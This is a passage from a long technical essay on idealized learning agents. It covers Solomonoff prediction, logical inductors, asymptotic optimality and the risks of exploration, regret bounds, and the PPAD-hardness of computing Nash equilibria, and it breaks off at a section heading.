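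Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to which Putnam's procedure can be applied. After $n$ symbols, of which $k$ were 1s, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This probability starts at 1/2, so the sequence begins with 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the next symbol is 1. That returns the probability to 1/2, and the next symbol is 0. The sequence continues to alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The pattern is easy to see, but Laplace's rule never predicts it better than a coin flip would. A better predictor would learn to alternate, but Putnam's procedure would then produce a different sequence that it fails to predict.

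A Solomonoff mixture succeeds on every computable sequence, and Putnam's argument does not apply to it because it is not computable. One can still define a sequence that contradicts every prediction the mixture makes, but no program can generate it. So no program can meet the requirement "predicts every computable sequence", but some limit-computable predictors can. An ordinary oracle, such as a halting oracle, only moves the problem up a level, because a predictor that uses it fails on some sequence that another program with the same oracle can generate.

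Reflective oracles stop this regress, but only by changing the measure of success from correct guesses to correct probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues' mixture learns to predict every member of its own class, including a program that queries the oracle about the mixture and then outputs the opposite of whichever symbol the mixture rates more likely. As with the program built to contradict the oracle about itself, the only stable outcome is a probability of 1/2, so the program's symbols eventually become almost fair coin tosses. The mixture still guesses only half of them correctly, but its probabilities are right, and no predictor could do better.

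Universality can be defined so broadly that none of these predictors achieves it. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* adapts a paradox about "the smallest number not nameable in under twenty words". Take any probability distribution over the whole numbers, and consider the smallest number to which it gives a probability below, say, one in $10^{1000}$. If the distribution has a short definition, that phrase is a short description of the number. A truly universal distribution should give a relatively high probability to anything with a short description, and this one does not. A commenter replied that a Solomonoff mixture gives extra weight only to descriptions from which a program can compute the object, and this phrase is not one of them. That seems a sound defence of the mixture for computable data, but accepting it means accepting that a predictor is only ever universal over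 some class that the theorist has chosen.

In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a related result about mathematical beliefs. Suppose a program revises its probabilities day by day, they converge to coherent limits, and it becomes certain of every true claim that all numbers pass some test a program can run. The claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes has this form. It seems reasonable to want certainty about such claims when they are true, since the program can check as many instances as it likes. A program that meets these conditions must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some true claims of a more complicated kind.

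Claims that a given program halts on every input illustrate why. If such a claim is false, there is some input on which the program never halts. The reasoner can check, one step at a time, that the program has not halted on that input, so the probability it assigns to the program never halting there goes to 1. The probability it assigns to the program halting on every input therefore goes to 0.

Now suppose that every true claim of this kind kept a limiting probability of at least 1 per cent. A program could then guess that a claim is true when its current probability is above half a per cent and false otherwise, and the guesses would settle on the right answer for every claim. But no program can do this, because the question of which programs halt on every input is not limit-computable. So some programs halt on every input even though the claim that they do has a limiting probability below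 1 per cent. The same argument works for any other threshold.

If beliefs need not be computable even in the limit, the conflict disappears, because one can assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Logical inductors avoid the conflict by never becoming certain of some true claims, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Whether this is a defect depends on how much one wants that certainty, and Sawin and Demski's theorem shows what any computable process would have to give up to get it.

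### Meeting the requirements trivially

A critic can accept all this and still object that a list of requirements was too easy to satisfy. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the grain of truth problem has a worthless solution. Given any Nash equilibrium of a known game, each player's class can be defined to contain only the strategy that the player uses in it. The players then satisfy the definition without learning anything, because each is already certain, correctly, of what the others will do and has a best response in its own class.

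Requirements are sometimes trivial to meet by accident. As first printed, the main theorem in the draft by Christiano and his colleagues required reflection only for sentences that do not mention the new probability symbol. A function whose only values are 0 and 1 easily meets that requirement. After a reader noticed, they added a missing prime mark, which extended the requirement to sentences about $P$ itself, which their proof already covered. Sentences like Alice's then rule out such a function, because assigning one of them 0 would force it to have the value 1, and vice versa.

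Unlimited computing power can also remove the difficulty that made a problem interesting. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to trust a successor it is about to build. If it can simulate the successor exactly, it can simply run the simulation and check the outcome. But a machine has to be larger than any machine it simulates exactly, so this solution works only for successors weaker than the agent. It avoids the hard part of the problem, which is trusting a successor at least as capable as the agent itself.

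The usual reply is to turn the complaint into a further requirement. For games, the class must contain every computable strategy, and the players must start with beliefs spread over the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues' class meets this requirement, but a single equilibrium does not. For successors, the agent must approve a design on general grounds, without knowing each action the successor will take. When researchers added this requirement for agents that search for proofs, they found that they no longer had a solution, even with unlimited computing power, which is some evidence that the revised problem was a real one.

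This process sometimes ends in contradiction, as it did when Alice had to know that her own beliefs met the condition. The critic must then decide which earlier requirement to drop, and both sides learn something about what must be sacrificed to keep the new one. It would be better to end with a list that essentially only one object satisfies, because that would leave no room for a trivial rival. Wyeth and colleagues ask how central or unique reflective oracles are among the solutions to the grain of truth problem, but they leave the question open. Reflective oracles also differ from one another.

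Even if only one object met the written requirements, a critic might still think that the requirements omit part of what people mean by learning or rational belief. The argument about short descriptions suggests that, for induction at least, critics will always be able to make a new complaint, because writing down a distribution makes it possible to describe something it neglects. Making these complaints is still useful, because each exact complaint produces either a new object or a new impossibility theorem, and mathematicians can check both.

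The reply works only for complaints that someone can state exactly and that the theorist agrees to take on. The objection that players have no reason to share a reflective oracle easily becomes a requirement that each player be allowed to bring a different one, which Wyeth and colleagues' proof does not meet. The objection that nobody can use the constructions is just as easy to make exact. A critic can require that the object run on an ordinary computer within a day, and AIXI, reflective oracles and the 2016 market algorithm all fail that requirement.

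## Guarantees that hold only in the limit

A computer fast enough to run the 2016 market algorithm would remove one objection to it, but its owner would still not know when to start trusting the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the $n$th sentence in a suitable series comes close to the right value $p_n$ by day $n$. Their definition of "comes close" is that for every margin of error $\varepsilon>0$ there is a day $N$ such that

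$$|\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)-p_n|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } n>N.$$

The definition puts no limit on $N$, which might be 50 or $10^{100}$ for a margin of 1 cent. Garrabrant and colleagues use "timely" to mean only that the market prices the $n$th sentence well by day $n$, perhaps long before its proof appears.

### Nonsense for the first $10^{100}$ days

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices on day 23 to zero. The same proof works if we replace its prices with random numbers for the first $10^{100}$ days, which is far longer than the universe's age of about five trillion days.

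If an efficient trader could exploit the ruined market, we could build a second trader for the original market that waits until the nonsense would have ended and then copies the first trader's orders. Those orders may depend on earlier prices, so the second trader carries a list of the nonsense prices and consults it whenever the first trader would look up one of those prices. The list is immense but fixed, so the second trader still counts as efficient.

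After day $10^{100}$ both traders place the same orders at the same prices. Their total gains differ only by the value of the first trader's early trades, which is bounded. So if the first trader could make unlimited gains at limited risk in the ruined market, the second could do so in the original market. No efficient trader can do that in the original market, so none can do it in the ruined one.

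While the prices are still nonsense, a trader might buy a share in a proved theorem every day at half price and end up with about $5\times10^{99}$ dollars. The criterion allows this because the sum is finite.

Everything that follows from the criterion alone is therefore also true of the ruined market, so the criterion cannot guarantee sensible prices in the first $10^{100}$ days. The 2016 algorithm may do much better than the criterion requires, but proving that would take a separate analysis of the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how running time relates to speed of convergence.

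### Why there is no general deadline

An owner might want a program that takes any sentence and any margin and computes a deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, its price must stay within that margin of a dollar after the deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such program exists for any logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic.

Suppose a program could take any sentence and margin and compute a deadline after which the sentence's price, if it is a theorem, must stay within that margin of a dollar. If the deadline for a margin of 10 cents were day 5,000, and the market priced the sentence at 85 cents on day 5,001, the sentence could not be a theorem. A program could therefore test any sentence by searching both for a proof and for a missed deadline at ever smaller margins. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the limiting price of a sentence that is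 not a theorem is below a dollar. The program would then decide which sentences are theorems, as it could if it computed the limiting prices, and no program can do that.

For any single theorem, convergence is eventually very fast. Once the proof has appeared, a trader could buy $n^k$ shares on day $n$, for any fixed power $k$, so the gap between the price and a dollar must eventually shrink faster than $1/n^k$. No program can work out, for every theorem, when this fast convergence begins, even on better hardware. Deadlines may still exist for narrower classes of sentences, such as those whose proofs have a known maximum length.

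### A limit on total error

Solomonoff prediction has a stronger guarantee. Let $\mu$ be the computable source of a sequence of 0s and 1s, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If $M$ is the Solomonoff mixture, Ray Solomonoff's bound on its expected squared errors, added up over all time, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

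Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before the $t$th. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. If a symbol is certain to be 1 and the mixture gives it a probability of 50 per cent, the error is one half, which adds a quarter to the total. If the source involves no chance, the mixture can therefore make at most about 1,386 predictions that bad, so it cannot predict nonsense for $10^{100}$ days.

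Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* also proves that the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Convergence alone is a weaker property than a finite sum of squared errors. For example, errors of $1, 1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt3, \ldots$ shrink to zero, but the sum of their squares, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$, grows without limit.

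Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* counts wrong guesses instead of squared errors, and compares the mixture with a predictor that knows the true source. If the informed predictor makes finitely many errors, so does the mixture. Otherwise the mixture's extra errors grow only in proportion to the square root of the number the informed predictor makes, so they become a negligible share of the total.

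Neither result determines when the errors will occur. A short program can output 0 until position $10^{100}$ and 1 from then on. When the switch comes, the mixture will assign another 0 a probability near 1, and it will be wrong. The bound limits how often this can happen, but someone who has seen a long run of good predictions cannot tell whether another bad one is coming.

The bound also requires the whole source to be computable, so it does not cover the earlier sequence whose odd digits follow no computable rule. A logical inductor still learns that sequence's even digits, but with no bound on its total error.

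### Agents that eventually act well

The usual measure of an agent is its shortfall, which is the expected future reward of the best policy minus that of the agent's own policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both policies start from the agent's present position. Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined strong and weak asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), and later work added a version "in mean".

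| Guarantee | What must happen in every computable environment | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | With probability 1, the shortfall tends to 0 | Any losses in the first $10^{100}$ cycles |
| Weak | With probability 1, the average shortfall so far tends to 0 | Infinitely many bad mistakes, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |
| In mean | The expected shortfall tends to 0 | Mistakes at any time, if their probability tends to 0 |

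Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other two. Lattimore and Hutter chose the weak version as the least demanding definition of its form that still makes sense, and found that no agent can meet even this one under some ways of discounting future reward.

AIXI does not satisfy any of the three in general. With a dogmatic prior, it can forever pull a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 when another gives 1, so its shortfall stays at one half. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring even with a much less contrived prior.

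In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second action never giving a reward, and one quarter to it giving 1 from the start. Each cycle of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent. Trying the second action at the start has a value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent explores.

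But if it tries the action in cycle 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. If the action starts to yield reward in cycle 1,000, the agent will miss half of what is available from then on.

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring, and occasional random actions are not enough. Suppose a lever works only in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and an agent explores with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$. The expected number of times it explores in those cycles is $1/2+1/4+1/8+\cdots=1$, however long it runs.

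Thompson sampling and BayesExp explore enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent called Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon stays bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring tends to 0.

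### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Cohen and colleagues prove that in a dangerous world, an agent with the strong guarantee will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They assume that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly the maximum reward forever.

Suppose a robot repeatedly comes to the edge of a cliff and has survived stepping off it seven times. If it never steps off again, its experience is also consistent with a second environment, in which the eighth step brings the maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee covers it. The robot would receive less than the maximum there, and its shortfall would not tend to 0. To satisfy the guarantee, it must therefore step off an eighth time. The same argument applies to the ninth step, and to every computable course of action in every recognisable situation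 that keeps recurring.

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred steps and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand. The robot can escape destruction only if the opportunities for destruction eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that no longer has such opportunities incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents with the weak guarantee.

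The proof reverses the idea behind dogmatic priors, which use an imagined hell to stop AIXI from ever trying the better lever. Here, an imagined heaven that nobody has any reason to believe in compels the agent to keep trying the worst lever. The agent can't dismiss this heaven as too unlikely, as a Bayesian agent could, because asymptotic optimality requires it to do well in every computable environment.

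As with Thompson sampling in unknown games, the guarantee still holds after the disaster, because the robot's shortfall is zero once no policy can earn any reward. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too great, even though this means it is not asymptotically optimal.

Their theorem is also a limit result. A robot could avoid cliffs for $10^{100}$ cycles before starting to run Inq and still have the strong guarantee. The theorem therefore does not show that a curious agent will come to harm within any given time. But a designer cannot offer the guarantee as evidence of safety, because in a world with traps, meeting it eventually requires the fatal experiment.

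Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control tends to 0. However, it may never match the best policy, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's judgement.

### Constants that hide the cost

Even an explicit time bound may have no practical use. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter describes an algorithm that is asymptotically at most five times slower than any method whose correctness and speed can be proved. He restricts the claim to provable methods because for some problems every algorithm has a faster alternative.

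Hutter's algorithm searches through all formal proofs. When it finds a proof that some program $p$ solves the problem within time $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, it adds $p$ to its candidates, and it runs the candidate with the best time bound. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), its running time is proportional to

$$5\,t_p(x)+d\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c,$$

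where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the bound $t_p(x)$. The constants $d$ and $c$ depend on the program but not on the input. If the bound is quick to compute, the first term dominates for large enough inputs, which is where the factor of five comes from.

The constant $c$ includes the search for the proof. There are more than $10^{300}$ strings of 1,000 bits, and a search in order of length might have to check most of them to find a proof that long. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, very short for a formal proof. If the best program needs a billion steps, the search could take more than $10^{290}$ times as long as running that program. The factor of five would matter only when the best program needed something like $10^{300}$ steps.

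### What a limit guarantee is good for

A limit guarantee excludes methods that would never learn, however much time or data they had. A market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents fails the criterion, and Laplace's rule fails to learn a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. Convergence is therefore a sensible minimum requirement for prediction, although a method that meets it may still be useless. It is harder to defend as a minimum for action, because an agent may have to give up convergence to stay alive.

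Defenders can also point out that statisticians often proved convergence before they had bounds for finite samples. In 1933, Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved that the distribution of values in a growing random sample converges to the population's distribution. In 1956, Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz bounded the error for a sample of a given size. With a constant Pascal Massart found in 1990, their bound implies that 738 observations are enough to estimate the proportion of the population below every possible value to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

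This precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't fit logical induction well, because no theorem ruled out a general bound for samples. Classification is a closer parallel. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some methods based on the nearest known examples eventually classify as well as possible, whatever the distribution of the data. In 1982, Luc Devroye showed that for any classification method and any sample size, some distribution makes the method perform badly. Statisticians obtain rates by assuming more about the data, for example that probabilities change smoothly. Theorists of agents who want rates will probably have to make similar assumptions.

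### Regret bounds

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, works on guarantees of this more restricted kind. Her latest full overview is *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A central measure in this programme is regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start.

Suppose an agent's regret after $T$ cycles is at most $10\sqrt T$. After 10,000 cycles it has lost at most 1,000, or 0.1 per cycle, and after a million cycles the average loss is at most 0.01. If acting at random loses half the available reward, the bound rules out an agent that acts at random for the first $10^{100}$ cycles, because that agent would exceed it after only 400. The bound can rule this out only because it states its constant. A proof that regret grows no faster than some unspecified multiple of $\sqrt T$ allows any finite period of random action, because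 the multiple can be as large as needed.

Regret also counts irreversible mistakes. An agent that destroys itself in cycle 100 loses reward in every later cycle, but its asymptotic shortfall is zero. Low regret is therefore a much stronger requirement than zero asymptotic shortfall. It is impossible to meet when a lever might either give reward forever or end all reward, and the agent can find out which only by pulling it.

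One response is to exclude traps, as Leike does when he studies regret in environments from which an agent can recover. Another is to provide a mentor. Cohen and colleagues describe a result of Kosoy's for an agent that sees the full state of a finite world. The mentor must always have some chance of choosing the best action, and the agent takes an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it there. The agent's total regret is then finite, which is a much stronger guarantee than Mentee's, but Mentee works in all computable environments.

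The more recent *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) relaxes the requirement for a complete model of the world by letting each model assign a set of probability distributions to a decision, instead of a single one. A model can then predict the even digits of a sequence and make no prediction about the odd ones, much as a trader in a logical inductor can limit its bets to what it predicts well. This could give some of the flexibility of logical induction while keeping a bound on losses.

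An agent with low regret can still be slow, because regret measures lost reward, not computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses computation in problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. Kosoy's publications also include *Stringological Sequence Prediction I* (2026), on efficient algorithms for predicting highly repetitive sequences. Such sequences are a tiny fraction of the computable sequences that a Solomonoff mixture can learn, but these algorithms, unlike the mixture, can run on a computer.

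## Nash equilibrium: an existence theorem whose object is hard to compute

Economists relied on Nash's existence theorem for half a century before anyone knew how hard it is to find an equilibrium. In 2005 and 2006, computer scientists gave strong evidence that no fast general method exists, but game theorists kept using the concept. This is the closest precedent for theorizing about ideal agents that nobody can run.

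### A game with three equilibria

Anna and Ben want to have dinner together, but Anna prefers Italian food and Ben prefers Thai. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives two such friends these payoffs:

| | Ben goes Italian | Ben goes Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes Italian | Anna 2, Ben 1 | 0 each |
| Anna goes Thai | 0 each | Anna 1, Ben 2 |

If both go to the same restaurant, Italian or Thai, neither gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are equilibria.

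In a third equilibrium, both players use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. Suppose Anna goes to the Italian restaurant with probability $p$. Ben then expects a payoff of $p$ from the Italian restaurant and $2(1-p)$ from the Thai one. He is willing to randomize only if these payoffs are equal, so $p = 2/3$. Likewise, Anna is willing to randomize only if Ben goes to the Thai restaurant with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability 4/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. Each would do better if they always met, even at the other's favourite restaurant.

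### How Nash proved his theorem

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. His 1950 proof used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and his 1951 proof used Brouwer's.

The idea is to let the players revise their strategies and look for a pair that they leave unchanged. Let $q$ be the probability that Ben goes Italian. If Anna always switched to her best response, she would go Italian whenever $q$ was above 1/3 and Thai whenever it was below. Her response would jump at 1/3, and Brouwer's theorem requires continuity. In the version of the proof that Roughgarden sketches, each player therefore pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between the old strategy and the new one. For Anna and Ben, the revised probabilities are

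$$p'=p+\frac{3q-1}{4},\qquad q'=q+\frac{3p-2}{4},$$

except that a result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. If both start by tossing a fair coin, Anna moves to 0.625 and Ben to 0.375, each towards their own favourite. The map leaves exactly three pairs unchanged, and they are the three equilibria.

In any finite game, a map of this kind is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. That point must be an equilibrium. If a player could gain by changing strategy, a small step toward the better strategy would bring a gain proportional to the size of the step and a penalty proportional to its square. For a small enough step, the gain would exceed the penalty, so the map would have moved the player.

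Applying the map repeatedly does not always lead to the fixed point. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, suppose the first player shows heads with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. Each application of the map moves this pair of probabilities about 12 per cent further from the equilibrium, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, note that the process in Nash's own proof also fails to converge.

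### Why trying every possibility fails

Anna and Ben's mixed equilibrium was easy to find because we assumed that each would use both actions. A player's support is the set of actions the player chooses with positive probability. Roughgarden points out that anyone who guesses both supports correctly can find the probabilities with two linear programs. A linear program is the problem of finding the best solution to a set of linear constraints, and computers can solve even large ones quickly.

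The hard part is guessing the supports. With two actions, each player has three possible supports, so there are nine pairs to try. With 50 actions, each player has about $10^{15}$ possible supports, so there are more than $10^{30}$ pairs. The payoffs are only 5,000 numbers, but a computer that tested a billion pairs a second might need 40 trillion years.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games follows a path from one candidate to the next until it reaches an equilibrium. It appears to be fast in practice, but in some games the path is exponentially long.

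### Solutions at the end of a path

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving that it is NP-complete. A typical NP-complete problem is to find values for a list of true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of constraints, or to report that none exist. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all of them.

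An equilibrium is also quick to check, but it always exists, so finding one is very unlikely to be NP-complete. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* credits the following argument to Nimrod Megiddo. Suppose someone could quickly translate any set of constraints into a game, and any equilibrium of that game back into either a solution or a correct report that there is none. Even if the constraints had no solution, the game would have an equilibrium, and anyone could use it to confirm that no solution exists. Every set of constraints without a solution would then have a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists do not believe.

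The argument does not apply to finding an equilibrium with a special property, because such an equilibrium may not exist. According to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), finding the equilibrium that gives a particular player the highest payoff is NP-hard.

Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1991 for problems that have a solution because a path must end somewhere. Anna and Ben's game shows the connection with fixed points. We can draw a square with $p$ along one side and $q$ along the other, divide it into tiny triangles, and colour each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which the map moves it. If a triangle has all three colours, the map moves its corners in conflicting directions. A continuous map can do this within a tiny triangle only if it hardly moves the corners at all, so each corner is an approximate fixed point.

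We can find such a triangle by treating each triangle as a room, and each side with one red and one yellow end as a door. A room with both red and yellow corners but not the third colour has two doors, a room with all three colours has one, and any other room has none. We can arrange the colours so that the outer wall of the square has exactly one door. Someone who enters there and never turns back cannot return to an earlier room, because that room would need a third door, and cannot leave the square, because the outer wall has no other door. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk must end in a room with a single door, which has all three colours.

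A grid with spacing 1/1000 divides the square into two million triangles, few enough for a computer to check. A game with 50 actions for each of two players has 98 independent probabilities instead of two, and an equally fine grid would have $10^{294}$ cells.

The general problem, called End of the Line, has no geometry, only a huge number of points, each with at most one point before it and one after it. The points therefore form separate paths and loops. A short program computes the neighbours of any point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends. Following the path to its end always works, but if each point has a 100-bit label, the path may pass through about $10^{30}$ points, which would again take 40 trillion years at a billion points a second.

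PPAD contains every search problem that a program can quickly translate into End of the Line. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if a program can also quickly translate End of the Line into it. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard, and they could be easy even if NP-complete problems are not. But researchers have looked for fast methods for decades without finding one, and any method that learns about a map only by evaluating it at chosen points needs exponential time to find a fixed point. Roughgarden adds that PPAD is hard if certain strong assumptions in cryptography are true.

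### Players as parts of a computer

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. It appeared at a conference in 2006, and the 2009 journal version extends the result to three players. Nash had used a fixed-point theorem to prove that equilibria exist. The hardness proof works in the opposite direction, turning the search for a fixed point into the search for an equilibrium of a game.

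The proof constructs a game whose equilibria carry out arithmetic. Each player either stops or goes, and the probability of going represents a number. Suppose players $x$ and $y$ go with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and we want a third player, $z$, to go with probability equal to their product, 0.3. A fourth player, $w$, earns the product of the first two probabilities by stopping and $z$'s probability by going, while $z$ earns a payoff for doing the opposite of $w$. If $z$ went with a probability above 0.3, $w$ would go, and $z$ would then prefer to stop. If the probability were below 0.3, $w$ would stop, and $z$ would then prefer to go. In equilibrium, $z$ must therefore go with probability exactly 0.3.

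Other groups of players add and compare numbers, and together they can evaluate a complicated map. The payoffs are set so that, in equilibrium, the players representing the map's input match those representing its output. An equilibrium therefore gives an approximate fixed point of the map.

In a game built to compare two numbers, the comparing player goes if the first number is larger and stops if it is smaller, but may do anything if they are equal. No choice of payoffs can determine what the player does at a tie, because one could then build a game with no equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem. A reflective oracle needs the same freedom at its cut-off. Daskalakis and his colleagues limit the errors that ties cause by averaging the map's values at many nearby points.

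This game has many players, so the proof divides them into three groups whose members do not interact with one another. Each group then gets one new player, called a lawyer, who acts for it. The lawyers also play a large version of rock, paper, scissors against one another, which forces them to give all their clients equal attention.

Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players. Most researchers had expected this case to be easier, because a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and a three-player game may not. But within months, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng noticed that the hardness construction only had to multiply probabilities by constants, which a two-player game can do. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) gives the full proof, and also proves that the prices at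 which supply equals demand in a standard model of an economy are PPAD-hard to compute.

### Approximate equilibria

In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. Chen and his colleagues show that even this weaker kind of equilibrium cannot be found in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Their result left open whether a polynomial-time method exists when $\varepsilon$ is fixed, for example at 1 per cent of the largest payoff.

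In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta had found a method for computing an approximate equilibrium. They start from an exact equilibrium, which Nash's theorem guarantees, and imagine drawing a sample of actions from each player's strategy. If each sample contains some fixed multiple of $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ actions, where $n$ is the number available, choosing at random from the samples is almost as good as the original strategies. Drawing these samples would require knowing the equilibrium, but they prove that suitable samples of this size exist, so an algorithm can find some by trying them all, without ever computing the exact equilibrium.

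For a fixed margin, the running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly as $n^{\log n}$. With 1,024 actions, and leaving out constants, this is about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with about $10^{308}$ for a method that takes $2^n$. But the constants are so large that with 50 actions and a margin of 0.1, the quasi-polynomial method is slower than trying every pair of supports.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some small fixed margin, no method can do much better than about $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps on games with $n$ actions. The proof assumes that End of the Line takes time close to exponential in the size of its description. It translates a description of size $m$ into a game with about $2^{\sqrt m}$ actions, so a description of size 100 becomes a game with about 1,024 actions. If End of the Line takes about $2^{100}$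 steps at that size, finding an approximate equilibrium of the game must take about as long, and $2^{100} = 1{,}024^{10}$, which is $n^{\log_2 n}$ for $n = 1{,}024$.

Rubinstein considers the assumption unlikely to fail. Roughgarden is less sure, writing that its plausibility is "far from clear", although no known technique seems likely to refute it. The result is therefore weaker evidence of hardness than PPAD-completeness. It also does not apply to coarse approximations, some of which fast algorithms can find.

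### Zero-sum games and correlated equilibrium

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are much easier. Let $A_{ij}$ be the first player's payoff when that player takes action $i$ and the second takes action $j$. The first player can choose probabilities $x_i$ to make the guaranteed payoff $v$ as large as possible:

$$\text{maximize } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\le\sum_i A_{ij}x_i\ \text{ for every } j.$$

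This is a linear program, and with 50 actions it has only 51 unknowns. The second player solves a similar one, and the two solutions form an equilibrium. All equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs, so it doesn't matter which one each player computes.

Players can also learn an equilibrium of a zero-sum game through repeated play. In smooth fictitious play, each player favours the actions that would have done best against the opponent's past moves, but still sometimes plays the others. The players' average strategies come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$.

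With three players, the zero-sum condition no longer makes an equilibrium easy to find. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. A fast method for finding equilibria in all three-player zero-sum games would therefore also find them in all two-player games.

Another way to make the problem tractable is to replace Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player their action in it, and no one can gain by disobeying. For example, a mediator could toss a coin and send Anna and Ben to the Italian restaurant on heads and the Thai one on tails. Each would then expect a payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

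Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a correlated equilibrium always exists. It is easy to find because the unknowns are the probabilities of combinations of actions, and the conditions on them are linear. For two players with 50 actions each, there are 2,500 probabilities and 4,900 conditions requiring that neither player gain by disobeying a recommended action. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomize independently, which makes the problem non-linear because unknown probabilities are multiplied together.

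Poker programs show why the number of players matters. In 2015, Michael Bowling and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of bets. Their program, Cepheus, used a learning method related to smooth fictitious play. Even a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of the larger forced bet per hand against it, on average. This bound also applies to untested opponents, because Cepheus approximates an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

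Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, but no theorem guaranteed that this would lead to an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium might not have protected it from losing, because a player can lose when the others follow different equilibria, as Anna does if she goes to the Italian restaurant while Ben goes to the Thai one. Brown and Sandholm therefore judged the program by its results against people. Its success shows that a system can play well without such a guarantee, but it is not evidence that Pluribus had found an equilibrium.

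### What hardness did to the concept

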